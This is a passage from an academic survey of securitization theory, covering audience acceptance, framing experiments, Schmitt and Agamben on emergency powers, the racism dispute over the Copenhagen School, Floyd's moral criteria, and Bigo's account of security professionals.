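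Wertman and Kaunert describe an example of an active audience from July 1914. The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister and chief of staff wanted to attack Serbia, but Emperor Franz Joseph, who alone could declare war, insisted on the support of the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza. Tisza opposed the war at first, then agreed on condition that Serbia receive an ultimatum beforehand. His bargaining decided whether the attack could go ahead and also changed the steps leading up to it. A synthesis like Côté's cannot establish how common such influence is, because scholars choose which cases to study and may prefer those with a visible argument between speaker and audience. But it gives good reason to stop assuming that audiences are passive.

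In her article on what defines successful securitization, Rita Floyd draws the opposite conclusion from the confusion over audiences and rejects the idea that an audience must sanction a securitization. She argues that if calling something a security issue is itself the act, its success should not depend on somebody else's acceptance. Wæver's own example of the bet weakens this argument, because somebody must accept a bet. Floyd's other argument, that the audience is "a normative concept in analytical disguise", is harder to answer. She means that the concept reflects Wæver's view of how security policy ought to be made, rather than observation of how governments make it.

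Leaving the audience out of the theory makes the researcher's work much easier. She can record who named a threat, what officials then did, and whether they gave the threat as their reason, without having to decide whether a silent public agreed. This also avoids circularity, because the measure now defines success rather than serving as evidence of a hidden state of mind.

If the theory discarded the audience, a prime minister who wins a vote and a dictator who ignores parliament would count as equally successful, although the difference between them is much of what makes securitization politically interesting. The theory would also no longer explain why officials bother to argue. Total Information Awareness lost its public funding because people outside the Pentagon refused to accept it, and a researcher who had discarded the audience would have to reintroduce those people under another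 name. In 2011, Balzacq thought that abandoning the audience would destroy the idea that people construct threats together, but that requiring its observable assent would exclude threats that become widely accepted without explicit agreement. He therefore kept the audience as one element among several.

Côté considers Floyd's argument a selective reading of the Copenhagen School. Murphy defends the audience by comparing it with a church congregation, which the priest calls together but which must itself say "amen". This answers the objection that an audience cannot be both passive and active, since a group summoned by someone else can still have a real part to play. The comparison is less useful for recognising consent, because congregations seldom refuse to say "amen".

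Treating acceptance as something that varies between cases is more workable. A researcher can first identify the claim and the measure, then find out whose agreement, if anyone's, made the measure possible. Survey experiments can help show whether a warning changes people's beliefs, but not whether those beliefs gave a government its powers.

### Acceptance in secret

Covert measures are a hard case for every version of the theory, because the public cannot accept a claim it has never heard. Voters could not object, for example, before the Israeli air force destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007. Wertman and Kaunert maintain that a covert decision still has an audience, and Salter makes a similar point about bureaucracies, where somebody has to approve a budget or amend a regulation. In such cases, acceptance means the agreement of a few ministers, officials, legislators or allies whom the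 securitizing actor has allowed to know about the decision.

Members of a secret committee may genuinely agree with the securitizing actor, and sometimes they refuse. But that actor often controls both who is admitted and what evidence they see, which is the most severe form of the selection problem Murphy identified. Members cannot ask an outside expert whether the threat is as serious as officials claim, and they cannot tell voters that they disagreed. Their consent may give a measure legal authority, but it is poor evidence that the wider society regards the danger as existential.

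Researchers usually learn about secret security decisions from leaks, declassified files or memoirs. The public's approval or anger at that point cannot show whether it would have consented beforehand. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since a secret measure that caused no dispute is less likely to come to light. Where officials needed only powers they already held, as in much routine security work, there may have been no audience that had to accept the claim.

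## What experiments show about public acceptance of security claims

In 2019 President Donald Trump told a television audience of about 40 million that Americans were dying because of a crisis at the Mexican border, and asked for $5.7 billion to build a barrier there. In a Harvard Harris poll that year, 51% of respondents agreed that there was a growing security crisis, and 49% thought it was mainly manufactured. McGillen (2021), in *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies*, uses the case to argue that securitization theory cannot explain why some warnings persuade people better than others. The poll cannot explain it either, because many respondents had probably made up their minds about the border before the speech.

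An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who receives the warning. With enough participants, those who read it and those who don't will hold similar opinions beforehand, so a clear difference afterwards probably comes from the warning. In *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson (2017) recommended using experiments to learn when securitizing moves are likely to succeed or fail.

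Researchers can randomize most of what a securitizing actor says, including the danger, the deadline and the remedy. In the invented republic, a whole sample could read the same reservoir figures, half with the prime minister's call for soldiers and half with a proposal for water meters. Researchers can also attribute the warning to different speakers. But they cannot give a speaker real authority, change what readers remember of past droughts, or assign emergency powers at random. Experiments therefore test only one part of the theory, namely whether a claim changes what members of the public believe or say they would support.

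### Changing the sense of threat

Vultee (2007), in *Securitization as a Theory of Media Effects*, gave 151 students from an introductory journalism course news articles on subjects such as terrorism and immigration. Each article had two versions, one with a security frame, meaning wording that presents an issue as a threat to a society's survival, and one without. The students received a mixture of the two. Vultee then asked whether each situation threatened "our way of life", whether the government could handle it and whether it called for extraordinary measures, and combined the answers into a score he called trust in government. The frame raised the score among students who supported the government but not among its opponents. The difference between the groups' reactions was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in scores that nothing else in the analysis explained.

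The score is hard to interpret because it combines things that the theory separates. A student who thought the threat was no worse but had more confidence in the president would score higher. Vultee had expected the frame to work as a mental shortcut, making readers less attentive and more willing to leave matters to the authorities. Readers did remember fewer details from the framed articles, but this happened among the government's opponents, whose trust had not changed. The frame did not make either group noticeably more anxious.

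*Securitization through the schoolbook?* (Ide, Detges and Leimeister, 2019) tested whether presenting climate change as a security risk makes action seem more urgent. In 2016, 359 German pupils aged 14 to 19 read textbook passages on climate change, all with the same account of the greenhouse effect. Some passages added that pupils could help by changing everyday habits, such as turning off the lights when leaving a room. The others added that climate change was a security risk that would probably lead to mass migration and violent conflict, with the war in Darfur as the first example. Pupils who read the security passage were 16% more likely to call action "very urgent" (95% confidence interval 5% to 26%). The two groups did not differ markedly on whether climate change was an important or an immediate problem.

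The light-switch passage implied that small efforts would be enough, so it was not neutral. Without a group that read only about the greenhouse effect, there is no way to know how much the alarming text raised the sense of urgency and how much the reassuring one lowered it. The schools had also volunteered. Of the 44 that the researchers contacted, five took part, and their teachers may have cared more than most about the climate.

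Schnyder (2021), in *How Does a Security Frame Affect Support for Refugee Protection*, included a control group that read nothing. In the summer of 2019, she recruited people in France and Germany through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Some read a paragraph warning that governments might be unable to tell refugees from terrorists. They rated the importance of refugee protection at 7.26 out of 10 on average, against 7.50 in the control group, and ranked it slightly lower among seven global issues. Yet 77% of them wanted their country to admit as many refugees as before or more, compared with 67% of the control group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

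Schnyder suggests that four years of living alongside refugees may have weakened the frame's effect, but she did not measure how much contact her participants had had. The small sample is a simpler explanation. Only 39 people read the warning and 46 did not, and groups that small can reliably reveal only a large effect, of roughly 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread). The study could easily have missed a shift like the one among the German pupils. The warning also began with a sympathetic definition of a refugee as someone forced to flee war or extreme violence, which may have offset some of what followed. Her result is therefore weak evidence that security frames don't work. She did not ask about extraordinary measures, so it provides no evidence about them.

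### Offering a way out

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde included a possible way out of the threat in the plot of a securitizing move, and experiments suggest they were right to. McGillen had 900 people read an invented newspaper article about foreign corruption as a threat to the United States, a subject he chose because few of them would already have strong views on it. Half then read about workable remedies, and half read about how difficult and expensive the problem was to fix. Among the 833 people who remained after he removed incomplete and inconsistent answers, those who had read about remedies rated the threat at 6.7 out of 10 on average and the others at 5.9, a difference of nearly 0.4 standard deviations.

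The result is surprising, because a danger that nobody can stop sounds worse than one that can be stopped. McGillen attributes it to people protecting themselves from unrelieved fear by rejecting the message. Participants who read about the difficulties were indeed more likely to feel manipulated and to call the article unconvincing or biased. But their version also raised doubts about whether fighting corruption abroad was worth the taxpayers' money, and those doubts could make the problem seem less important even if readers felt no fear. Because every participant read the threatening part, the experiment measures the effect of adding a remedy to a warning, but not the effect of the warning alone.

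Whether a measure is likely to work also affects how people judge it. In 2016, some months after the Paris attacks, Trüdinger and Ziller (2022), in *Considered effective?*, showed each of 774 people in Germany three short scenarios about a planned terrorist attack. The scenarios varied at random in who was planning the attack, how soon it would happen, what means it would use, whom it would target, how many casualties it would cause, and whether surveillance was relatively certain to prevent it. Participants then said how far they would accept monitoring of phone calls and online activity.

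Being told that surveillance would work raised support more than any other feature. Trüdinger and Ziller report an increase of 0.31 to 0.64 standard deviations, depending on the type of surveillance. That may be too high, because their regression results on the original 0-to-10 scale are about the same size. The gain would then be only about a third to two-thirds of a point. Either way, it was larger than the gain from raising the expected harm from several injuries to many deaths.

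Participants were about as willing to accept surveillance when an attack was expected in the coming months as when it was expected within days. This finding fits poorly with securitization theory, which relies heavily on the idea of a point of no return, although "the coming months" may already have sounded urgent so soon after the Paris attacks.

Every scenario contained a terrorist plot, so the experiment cannot establish that effectiveness matters more than threat. Trüdinger and Ziller did ask participants how much they feared terrorism, and the more fearful were more willing to accept surveillance without a warrant. But fear was not randomly assigned, and the more fearful participants may have differed from the others in many ways. Participants who feared for their own privacy and freedom gave less weight to whether mass surveillance would work, and among the most worried, its effectiveness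 made no detectable difference.

### From belief to extraordinary measures

People accept that a threat exists much more readily than they agree to suspend the rules. The alarming passage had at most a weak direct effect on the German pupils' support for any measure. Ide and colleagues found tentative signs of an indirect effect, in which the passage made action seem more urgent and so made pupils more willing to accept stricter climate laws and limits on their own consumption. That calculation assumes that the passage could affect support only through urgency, which is doubtful because the comparison passage was itself advice about personal habits. Stricter laws are also part of normal politics. The passage did not clearly increase support for the most exceptional proposal, German interference in countries that failed to protect the climate, either directly or through urgency.

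One of McGillen's smaller experiments had a similar result. He asked 200 American climate sceptics to write about either their own death or being shamed in public, then to read an article presenting climate change as a security threat. Those who wrote about death rated the threat higher, at 2.9 out of 10 against 2.1, but did not differ significantly in their support for a security response. He had predicted that thoughts of death would make the sceptics hold on to their scepticism, so even the higher threat rating was unexpected and needs to be replicated. In two further experiments with 300 people each, readers of climate warnings reported more fear than readers of a neutral text about political science, but showed no more dogmatism or thoughts of death.

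Respondents tend to give little support to measures that plainly break the rules. In the German surveillance study, average support was 8.6 out of 10 for monitoring suspects with a warrant, 5.2 for monitoring suspects without one, and 2.0 for monitoring as many citizens as possible without one. These respondents had just read about a coming terrorist attack.

bin Oslan (2025), in *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, found a similar pattern among 3,281 American adults who had read a warning about conflict with China. On a seven-point scale, they leaned towards more inspection of social media, with an average of about 4.7, but against letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security, with an average of about 3.3. Neither study included people who had read no warning, so the averages cannot show whether support would have been lower still without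 one.

The largest body of evidence on support for measures comes from a survey rather than an experiment. The International Social Survey Programme asked people whether their government should have the right to monitor emails and other internet traffic. A later question, which mentioned measures taken "in the name of national security", was about collecting information on anyone in the country without their knowledge. Among more than 22,000 people in 29 countries, 33% were more supportive on the later question, 20% were less supportive and 47% gave the same answer. Average support rose, but the mention of security may not be the reason, because the two questions describe different kinds of surveillance and always came in the same order.

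### Whose warning, and which public

bin Oslan's main purpose was to find out whether people give up liberties more readily when the warning comes from their own side. His participants, whom YouGov interviewed in October 2023, all read the same text about Chinese spying and cyberattacks. At random, it came from a think tank described as non-partisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning. Across the whole sample, the label moved average answers by no more than about 0.13 points on the seven-point scale, and none of those differences was significant.

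Party affected a few results, though not consistently. Republicans were about 0.4 points less willing to support a ban on certain social media platforms when the warning came from a Democratic-leaning think tank, which fits the idea that people discount warnings from the other side. But they were also less willing to let the president ignore the courts when the warning came from a Republican-leaning one. Bin Oslan suggests that any mention of party reminded them that the president, Joe Biden, was a Democrat. He proposed this explanation after seeing the results. Some differences may also be due to chance, because he made several comparisons on each of six questions.

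A think tank is also a weak securitizing actor compared with a president. bin Oslan accepts that stronger speakers might have had more effect, but notes that earlier experiments using presidents or presidential candidates did not find that foreign threats changed how polarized Americans were. He also cites a 2025 experiment by Schwartz and Tierney, in which making a threat more detailed and specific was not enough to sway respondents.

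In the 29-country survey, neither voting for the governing party nor being on the left or right made a significant difference to how people responded to the mention of security. That conflicts with Vultee's result, though a vote is a rough measure of trust, and his students were reading news rather than answering a policy question. Responses varied much more with the kind of country. People in Norway and Sweden were far more favourable when the question mentioned national security, while people in Hungary, India and Turkey were on average less favourable. Citizens of less liberal states may take "national security" to mean the government's own safety, which would fit Wæver's account of how such appeals lost their force in Eastern Europe.

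### Beyond the questionnaire

None of the pupils, students and online volunteers in these studies had the power to authorize anything. A minister who hears a warning may have access to intelligence, colleagues to consult and a career to protect. She can also bargain, as Tisza did in 1914, which a survey respondent choosing a number on a scale cannot do. Public opinion may still influence what ministers dare to do, but none of these studies measured that influence.

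Outside experiments, people also hear the same warning many times, often alongside objections to it. Vultee found that in October 2001 the *Washington Post* used the phrase "war on terror" in its own voice in about 90% of mentions. By 2004 the figure was about half, while at the *New York Post* it was still roughly three-quarters. Readers of the two papers therefore received quite different messages over several years, but they had chosen their newspapers, so any difference in their beliefs might have existed before they read the coverage. Repetition also complicates experiments. If participants, including those in the control group, have heard for years that refugees may be terrorists, one more paragraph saying so will add little, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the claim has no effect.

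How long the effects last is just as uncertain. McGillen expected his corruption experiment to take about six minutes, and the German pupils answered their questions straight after reading. A change in opinion that fades within a week could still help a government that needs a vote the next day, but it would not show that people had come to see the issue as a lasting threat. To find that out, researchers would have to question the same people again months later, after they had heard the other side.

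## Emergency powers, Carl Schmitt and whether exceptional politics can be justified

Even when the public believes a warning, it can be wrong to grant the powers the warning is used to justify. Long before anyone studied securitization, lawyers and philosophers argued about whether a government should ever be free to set the law aside. The German jurist Carl Schmitt gave an influential answer in the 1920s. Securitization theory has so much in common with his work that critics have asked whether people who use the theory also adopt some of his politics.

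Schmitt joined the Nazi Party on 1 May 1933. In the summer of 1934, after Hitler had dozens of opponents and former allies killed without trial, Schmitt defended the killings in an article called "The Führer Protects the Law". In 1936 he organized a conference on ridding German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. The SS denounced him as an opportunist later that year and he lost his party posts, but he remained a professor in Berlin until 1945 and never recanted. His main writings on emergency and enmity date from before 1933, and in 1932 he was still arguing that parties hostile to the constitution should not be able to take power legally. Scholars still disagree about how far his earlier books prepared the way for his support of the Nazi regime.

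### The sovereign and the enemy

Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He was writing under the Weimar constitution, whose Article 48 allowed the president to suspend seven basic rights if public order was seriously disturbed. Schmitt argued that a legal text cannot specify in advance when an emergency exists or what officials must do about it, because the worst emergencies are the ones nobody foresaw. Somebody has to decide both, and Schmitt considered that person the sovereign, regardless of whom the constitution named. He distinguished the exception from chaos because the state remains while the law recedes, and the sovereign aims to restore a situation in which rules can apply again.

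Suppose the invented republic's prime minister sends the soldiers to the wells without the required vote, and parliament orders them back. If the soldiers obey her instead of parliament, Schmitt would call her sovereign.

In *The Concept of the Political*, which he expanded in 1932, Schmitt argued that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, as morality rests on the distinction between good and evil. He used "enemy" to mean a hostile group, not a personal rival. The enemy need not be evil, and trading with it may even be profitable, but the conflict must be one that could end in killing. Politics therefore has no subject matter of its own. A quarrel about religion or wages becomes political when it is intense enough to divide people into camps that might fight. Schmitt also held that only the people involved, not a neutral third party, can judge whether an opponent threatens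 their way of life.

Library of Social Science's *'Postmodernising' Security* (2015) offers a milder interpretation, in which Schmitt's enemy is a recognized equal rather than someone to convert or annihilate, and war between enemies has limits. Schmitt did fear that wars fought in the name of humanity would be especially cruel, because each side could treat the other as less than human. But he also wrote that in a crisis the state may have to identify enemies among its own people, and four years after the expanded edition he was helping to cast German Jews as enemies.

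### What the theory shares with Schmitt

Michael Williams showed in a 2003 article, *Words, Images, Enemies*, that the Copenhagen School defines security much as Schmitt defined politics. For the School, any subject becomes a security matter when it becomes a question of survival, and for Schmitt, any quarrel becomes political in the same way. Both accounts also involve a break with ordinary rules that the rules themselves cannot authorize.

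Williams found the main difference between Schmitt's theory and securitization theory in the speech act. Schmitt's sovereign decides and owes nobody an explanation, whereas a securitizing actor makes a claim that succeeds only if an audience accepts it. The audience can ask for reasons and find them poor. Williams compared this with the work of Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based legitimate authority on argument. On this reading, a securitizing move is a decision that the speaker has to defend in public and that the public can reverse.

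Securitization theory also differs in not requiring a human enemy. Speakers often supply one anyway, as Gore did with AIDS, perhaps because an enemy makes an emergency easier to explain.

How much audience acceptance limits the decision depends on the version of the theory. In 1995, Wæver defined a security problem as whatever elites declare to be one, and supported the definition with a passage from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that whoever is responsible for peace and defence has a right to the necessary means, and must also judge those means and whatever stands in the way. That is very close to the position of Schmitt, who admired Hobbes. Wæver added that rulers could easily use this power for selfish ends and that this was hard to prevent. The 1998 book moved the theory away from Schmitt by giving the audience a veto, though the veto does little to limit a securitizing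 actor who can choose the audience.

In a 2011 article, Wæver described the theory as having a Schmittian concept of security and an Arendtian concept of politics. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who fled Nazi Germany, thought that politics happens between people who act together, and that no one person controls the outcome because it depends on how the others respond. A prime minister therefore cannot securitize the wells alone, since her power to do so comes from the people who go along with her. Arendt's concept also suggests that when an issue becomes a matter of survival, a society loses some of the room its members have to respond in unexpected ways. Wæver and Buzan stress that she considered politics as she described it rare and fragile, not the usual condition of Western countries.

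McDonald notes that in 1995 Wæver treated security as the opposite of politics, yet Wæver also insists that securitizing something is a political choice. These claims can both be true if the first describes what follows securitization and the second describes the decision to securitize. Parliament's vote to send in the army is political in Arendt's sense because members could have voted the other way, but after the vote the farmers can argue only with soldiers.

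### What exceptional politics does to democracy

Jef Huysmans, of the Paris School, described securitization as a technique of government that creates order through the fear of violent death. People who think they may die are more willing to follow whoever offers protection. This gives a government a reason to maintain that fear, whether or not the original danger remains.

Huysmans also thought that researchers might contribute to the problem. A scholar who writes a book on migration as a security issue, even to criticize the idea, repeats the association and may help make it seem natural. He called this the normative dilemma of speaking and writing security. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) reports that Wæver has acknowledged the risk. The risk seems small for one academic book but larger for a report commissioned by an interior ministry.

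Claudia Aradau objected to securitization on more directly democratic grounds in 2004. Democratic procedure is slow because people need time to examine a proposal and object to it, and emergency procedure cuts that time short. Securitization also divides people into those to protect and those to fear, whereas in a democracy anyone should be able to make a claim as an equal. Aradau concluded that people should oppose security with emancipation, meaning a politics in which excluded groups claim the same rights as everyone else.

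She also pointed out that an issue can leave the security agenda without returning to public debate, because officials may hand it to experts who manage it as a technical risk. Wæver and Buzan accept this correction and say that their early work equated desecuritization with politicization too simply. Her objection to speed is less convincing when the danger is close. If a reservoir will be empty in three weeks, a three-month consultation will not protect anyone's equality. But officials can exaggerate the urgency, and a hurried parliament has little chance of finding out.

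### Agamben's permanent exception

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben took the argument much further in *State of Exception*, published in English in 2005, claiming that the exception has become a normal way of governing in democracies as well as dictatorships. His central historical example is the decree that Hitler's government obtained on 28 February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, to suspend basic rights under Article 48. The Nazis never repealed it, so their rule was legally an exception that lasted twelve years. Agamben saw a similar pattern in President George W. Bush's order of November 2001, which allowed the American military to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Because the detainees were neither prisoners of war nor charged with a crime, Agamben thought the order removed them from the law altogether.

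In *The Jargon of Exception* (2008), Huysmans objected that this picture contains only a sovereign and a helpless individual. It leaves out the courts, campaigners, journalists and political parties that stand between them and sometimes win. The American detention camp at Guantánamo Bay partly supports his objection. The Supreme Court's rulings did not close the camp, but the court ruled in 2004 that detainees could challenge their detention in American courts, rejected Bush's military tribunals in 2006, and ruled in 2008 that the constitution protected the detainees' right to a hearing.

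The legal scholar Fleur Johns objected on different grounds in 2005, arguing that Guantánamo was full of law, with procedures, review boards and written rules for almost everything. If she is right, Agamben misdescribed the camp, and lawyers can organize indefinite detention without suspending law.

The Covid-19 pandemic also counts against Agamben's claim. In February 2020 he called the epidemic an invention and predicted that governments would use it to extend exceptional powers without limit. Governments did restrict movement more severely than at any time since the Second World War, but the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed in March 2022, and Italy ended its state of emergency the same month. A more modest version of his claim is more plausible. France ended a two-year state of emergency in November 2017, but only after its parliament had written several emergency powers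 into ordinary law.

### Parliaments in security politics

Agamben, Schmitt and the Copenhagen School all rely on a fairly sharp contrast between exception and normality. Andrew Neal questions this contrast in *Security as Politics* (2019), where he uses archives and interviews with politicians to trace British security politics from the 1980s onwards. He found that a small circle of ministers and officials once handled security, and that most members of Parliament left it alone. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had no basis in statute until 1989, and a committee of parliamentarians began to oversee the intelligence agencies only in 1994. Since then, security has become part of ordinary political work, with members holding inquiries, questioning ministers and amending security bills.

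Parliaments sometimes refuse to grant exceptional powers. In November 2005, four months after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, Blair's government asked the House of Commons to let the police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. The Commons rejected this by 322 votes to 291. Three years later the House of Lords rejected a 42-day limit by 309 votes to 118, and the government dropped the proposal. These defeats suggest that appeals to security don't silence debate as thoroughly as securitization theory sometimes implies, even in the years just after an attack.

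But Parliament's involvement did not stop police powers from growing. On the day it rejected 90 days' detention without charge, the Commons doubled the existing limit from 14 days to 28. Members had debated and voted in the usual way, yet they gave the police a power that few politicians would have proposed ten years earlier. This is hard to classify as either exceptional or normal politics. The Copenhagen School can reply, as Wæver has done in later work, that securitization reduces political openness only relative to what came before. That reply preserves the definition but conflicts with Neal's account, in which British security policy was more open to debate in the 2000s than in the 1980s, when governments spoke about it less.

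### The dispute over racism

The most bitter argument about normal politics began in August 2019 with Howell and Richter-Montpetit's *Is securitization theory racist?* (2019), which argued that racist thought is part of the theory's foundations. In their reading, the Copenhagen School idealizes normal politics as reasoned, civilized dialogue and treats securitization as a return to an uncivilized state of nature. They argued that it places progress in Europe while overlooking European colonial violence, finds "primal anarchy" above all in Africa, and puts order before justice. Duck of Minerva's *It isn't just about Wæver and Buzan* (2020) treats their reading as tendentious and says they wanted security studies to drop both the theory and the word "securitization".

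Wæver and Buzan repeated that normal politics means only whatever was normal in a given place, and then disputed Howell and Richter-Montpetit's evidence. They say that two of the three longest quotations in the article come from a passage in the 1998 book where they set out a possible objection to their own view before rejecting it. The third was by the philosopher Marina Sbisà, but Howell and Richter-Montpetit attributed it to Wæver, who had used it as the epigraph to an article. The journal *Security Dialogue* issued a correction, which Wæver and Buzan considered incomplete.

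They also deny presenting Europe as naturally peaceful. In their account, European integration was itself partly a securitization, in which the threat was a return to Europe's own violent past. They say they cited alarming writers on Africa, such as Robert Kaplan, as examples of people presenting threats, without endorsing them. They searched their two main books for "dialogue" and "reason" and found that the words almost never appear, and never as a description of politics. That search is weak evidence, since a theory can rest on an assumption its writers never state. The misattributed quotations are a more serious problem for the critics, because much of their argument about a state of nature depended on them.

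One part of Howell and Richter-Montpetit's criticism still holds. They wrote of "the racial violence of normal liberal politics", which the theory has difficulty detecting because it focuses on departures from what was normal. Suppose that the republic's police have always beaten labourers from the south. A Copenhagen researcher would find no securitization, because nobody has declared an emergency or broken with custom. Saying that normal politics is an empty category does not solve this. Wæver and Buzan answer that a theory can be applied to subjects it has not yet covered, and they list studies that apply theirs to racism. In their 2003 book, they examined American writers who presented growing diversity as a threat to the nation. That approach works better for racism declared in the language of survival than for routine discrimination. This limits what the theory covers, but it does not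 show that the theory is founded on racist thought.

The dispute soon turned to how scholars should treat one another. Wæver and Buzan accused the critics of academic fraud and wanted the journal to retract the article. Richter-Montpetit's department, International Relations at the University of Sussex, objected to attacks on the critics' integrity and to pressure on journals to retract work on race. Uniavisen, the University of Copenhagen's newspaper, reported on open letters against Wæver and Buzan's reply, including one from a group within the British International Studies Association that feared the reply would discourage young scholars from studying race and colonialism.

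### When securitization might be right

Wæver generally prefers desecuritization but allows exceptions. In 2000 he wrote that an analyst should try to help shape Europe to produce the least insecurity and violence, even if that occasionally meant using "the dubious instrument of securitisation". He gave no test for recognizing those occasions.

Taureck defended the absence of such a test. She argued that securitization theory is a tool for finding out what security does, while critics such as Aradau want to know what it should do. A researcher can establish that parliament securitized the wells without deciding whether it was right to do so. Taureck accepted Huysmans's point that researchers are never wholly neutral, but thought it secondary because politicians still make the choice to securitize. She thought moral judgement belonged in a broader field that Wæver called securitization studies,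 where it could supplement the theory's findings.

Rita Taureck, who later published as Rita Floyd, wrote the fullest moral theory of securitization. *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts just war theory, which sets conditions for starting, fighting and ending a war. The table paraphrases her eleven criteria and applies them to the republic.

| Stage | Floyd's criterion | In the case of the wells |
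|---|---|---|
| Starting | An objective existential threat exists | The water really will run out, and people cannot live without it |
| Starting | The referent object deserves protection because it meets basic human needs | A state that feeds its people qualifies; one that starves a minority does not |
| Starting | The securitizing actor sincerely intends to protect that object | The prime minister is not out to ruin farmers who vote against her |
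| Starting | The expected good outweighs the expected harm | The water saved is worth the lost harvests |
| Starting | Success is reasonably likely, and likelier than with the alternatives | Soldiers would save more water than meters and higher prices |
| Conduct | The measures address only the threat that justified them | Soldiers seal wells but do not search homes for opposition leaflets |
| Conduct | The measures are likely to work and do the least harm possible | Families keep enough water for drinking and cooking |
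| Conduct | Officials respect the relevant human rights | Nobody shoots or tortures a farmer who resists |
| Ending | Securitization stops once the threat is over, or at once if it was unjust | The soldiers leave when the reservoirs recover |
| Ending | Officials announce the end and withdraw the measures and the language | The prime minister says publicly that the emergency is over |
| Ending | Officials take steps to prevent a relapse | The state compensates farmers and repairs the wells |

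The criterion that the threat be real departs furthest from the Copenhagen School, because Floyd thinks some threats exist whether or not anyone has named them. These threats can come from enemies who intend harm, from people who cause it unintentionally, or from nature. The criterion on the referent object excludes cases that a purely factual test would allow. The apartheid government in South Africa was right to think its political order might not survive, but under Floyd's theory that order had no claim to protection.

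Floyd does not require an audience's consent, consistent with her earlier argument that securitization can succeed without it. A dictator who seals the wells for good reasons, does little harm and then withdraws the soldiers could therefore meet all eleven criteria without consulting anyone. Readers who value securitization theory for its democratic commitments may find that hard to accept. Floyd could reply that a vote does not make an unjust measure just, with the Commons vote on Iraq as an example. But consent also matters because seeking it forces officials to explain themselves before they act, when mistakes are easier to correct.

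In *The Duty to Secure* (2024), Floyd argued that securitization is sometimes obligatory. A government that is permitted to use emergency measures has a duty to do so only if the threat is grave enough and gentler options have failed. States owe this duty first to their own populations, and sometimes they or international bodies owe it to outsiders as well. This corrects a bias in the earlier debate, which discussed the harm done by emergency powers far more than the harm done by inaction. Governments can also use the argument to defend emergency measures as required rather than merely permissible. A prime minister could tell parliament, for example, that it would be wrong not to deploy the army.

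The verdict then depends on who applies the criteria. Floyd wrote them so that scholars and citizens could hold officials to account, but in an emergency the first person to use them is usually the official who wants the powers. That official may be sincere but mistaken, and the evidence may be secret. Outsiders often can't apply the criteria until much later. In 2016, thirteen years after the invasion of Iraq, a British public inquiry under John Chilcot concluded that the government had joined the war before peaceful options were exhausted, and had presented its judgements about Iraqi weapons with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

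Courts can intervene sooner, though they tend to judge the response more confidently than the threat. After the attacks of September 2001, the British government declared a public emergency threatening the life of the nation and began to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004, eight of nine judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the policy. Most of the nine accepted that an emergency existed, because they considered this largely a political judgement for ministers and Parliament. The majority objected that the policy was disproportionate and discriminatory, since British suspects who were just as dangerous remained free. Only Lord Hoffmann rejected the claim that there was an emergency. He thought that Nazi Germany had threatened Britain's survival and that al-Qaeda did not. He accepted that terrorists might kill a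 great many people, but disagreed with his colleagues about what it takes to threaten the life of a nation.

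## How security agencies define threats through routine work

Most security work goes ahead without a declared emergency, so courts have no emergency to rule on. Police officers compare lists, customs officers count seizures and visa clerks turn people away, all under powers they already hold. Didier Bigo, the French political scientist most closely identified with the Paris School, argues that this daily work shapes much of what a society treats as dangerous. On his account, a prime minister who warns of a threat on television may only be repeating a description that officials have used for years.

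### A field of professionals

Bigo took his main concept, the *field*, from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A field is a social world whose members compete for the same rewards. Painters, dealers and critics, for example, form a field. They disagree about what good art is, but they agree that the question matters and that outsiders have little to contribute. Each member's position depends on what Bourdieu called *capital*, which can be money, rank, reputation or knowledge that others lack. Years in a field also give people a *habitus*, learned ways of seeing and acting that feel to them like common sense.

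Bigo's field of security consists of police officers, border guards, soldiers and intelligence officers, along with private firms and some academics. *‘Securitization’ revisited* notes that the academics usually lend scientific standing to what the others claim to know. Agencies compete for budgets, staff and the authority to define which dangers matter most. Even bitter rivals can agree that people with access to police and intelligence files understand the dangers best. Davidshofer, Tawfik and Hagmann (2016) credit the concept of the field with adding a finer sociological analysis to accounts based mainly on discourse. Researchers who study the field can examine what an official said about a threat and also uncover what the official's agency stood to gain.

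In the invented republic, for example, the permit office has begun sending its list of well owners to the police, who want it because thieves are stealing pumps. The police compare the list with their own files, notice that some farmers employ foreign labourers, and pass the names to the border guard. The border guard, which is short of money, starts to publish a yearly count of "water-related offences" that adds together stolen pumps, expired permits and labourers without papers. Within three years the count has doubled, partly because more officers are counting, and a newspaper reports a wave of water crime by foreigners. Nobody has lied or asked parliament for new powers, but by the time the prime minister makes her broadcast, many viewers already associate wells with crime by foreigners.

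### One continuum of threat

Bigo calls this kind of chain a security continuum, in which officials treat separate problems as parts of one danger. Bigo (1993) showed in *Terrorisme, drogue, immigration* how writers on European security had built one. They generalized from a few real cases, assumed the cases were connected, inferred an enemy's intention behind them and recommended more coercion. Often the only connection was that terrorism, drugs, mafias and immigration appeared in the same list.

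The people on such lists may not even be allies. When Colombian traffickers arrived on their territory, the Sicilian and Neapolitan mafias were alarmed and tried to eliminate them as often as they bargained with them. Vocabulary could also create a connection, as when some intelligence services used "grey zone" both for parts of the Amazon where traffickers produced cocaine and for rebellious suburbs in France.

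These links let agencies carry public approval from one problem to the next. Few people object when the police pursue terrorists or heroin dealers. If officials present illegal border crossing as part of the same danger, their work on migrants gains some of that approval, and explanations based on poverty or inequality get less attention. In 1993, Bigo expected the police to take over much of immigration management from the ministries of foreign and social affairs.

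He also thinks that labeling a group a threat can help make it one. Young people whom officials treat as an internal enemy may come to take pride in that image, and any violence that follows will seem to confirm the original warning. This is plausible, but he does not measure how often it happens. He accepts that bombings, trafficking and the corruption of officials are proper causes for concern, but he objects to treating them as the work of a single enemy.

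### Governing through unease

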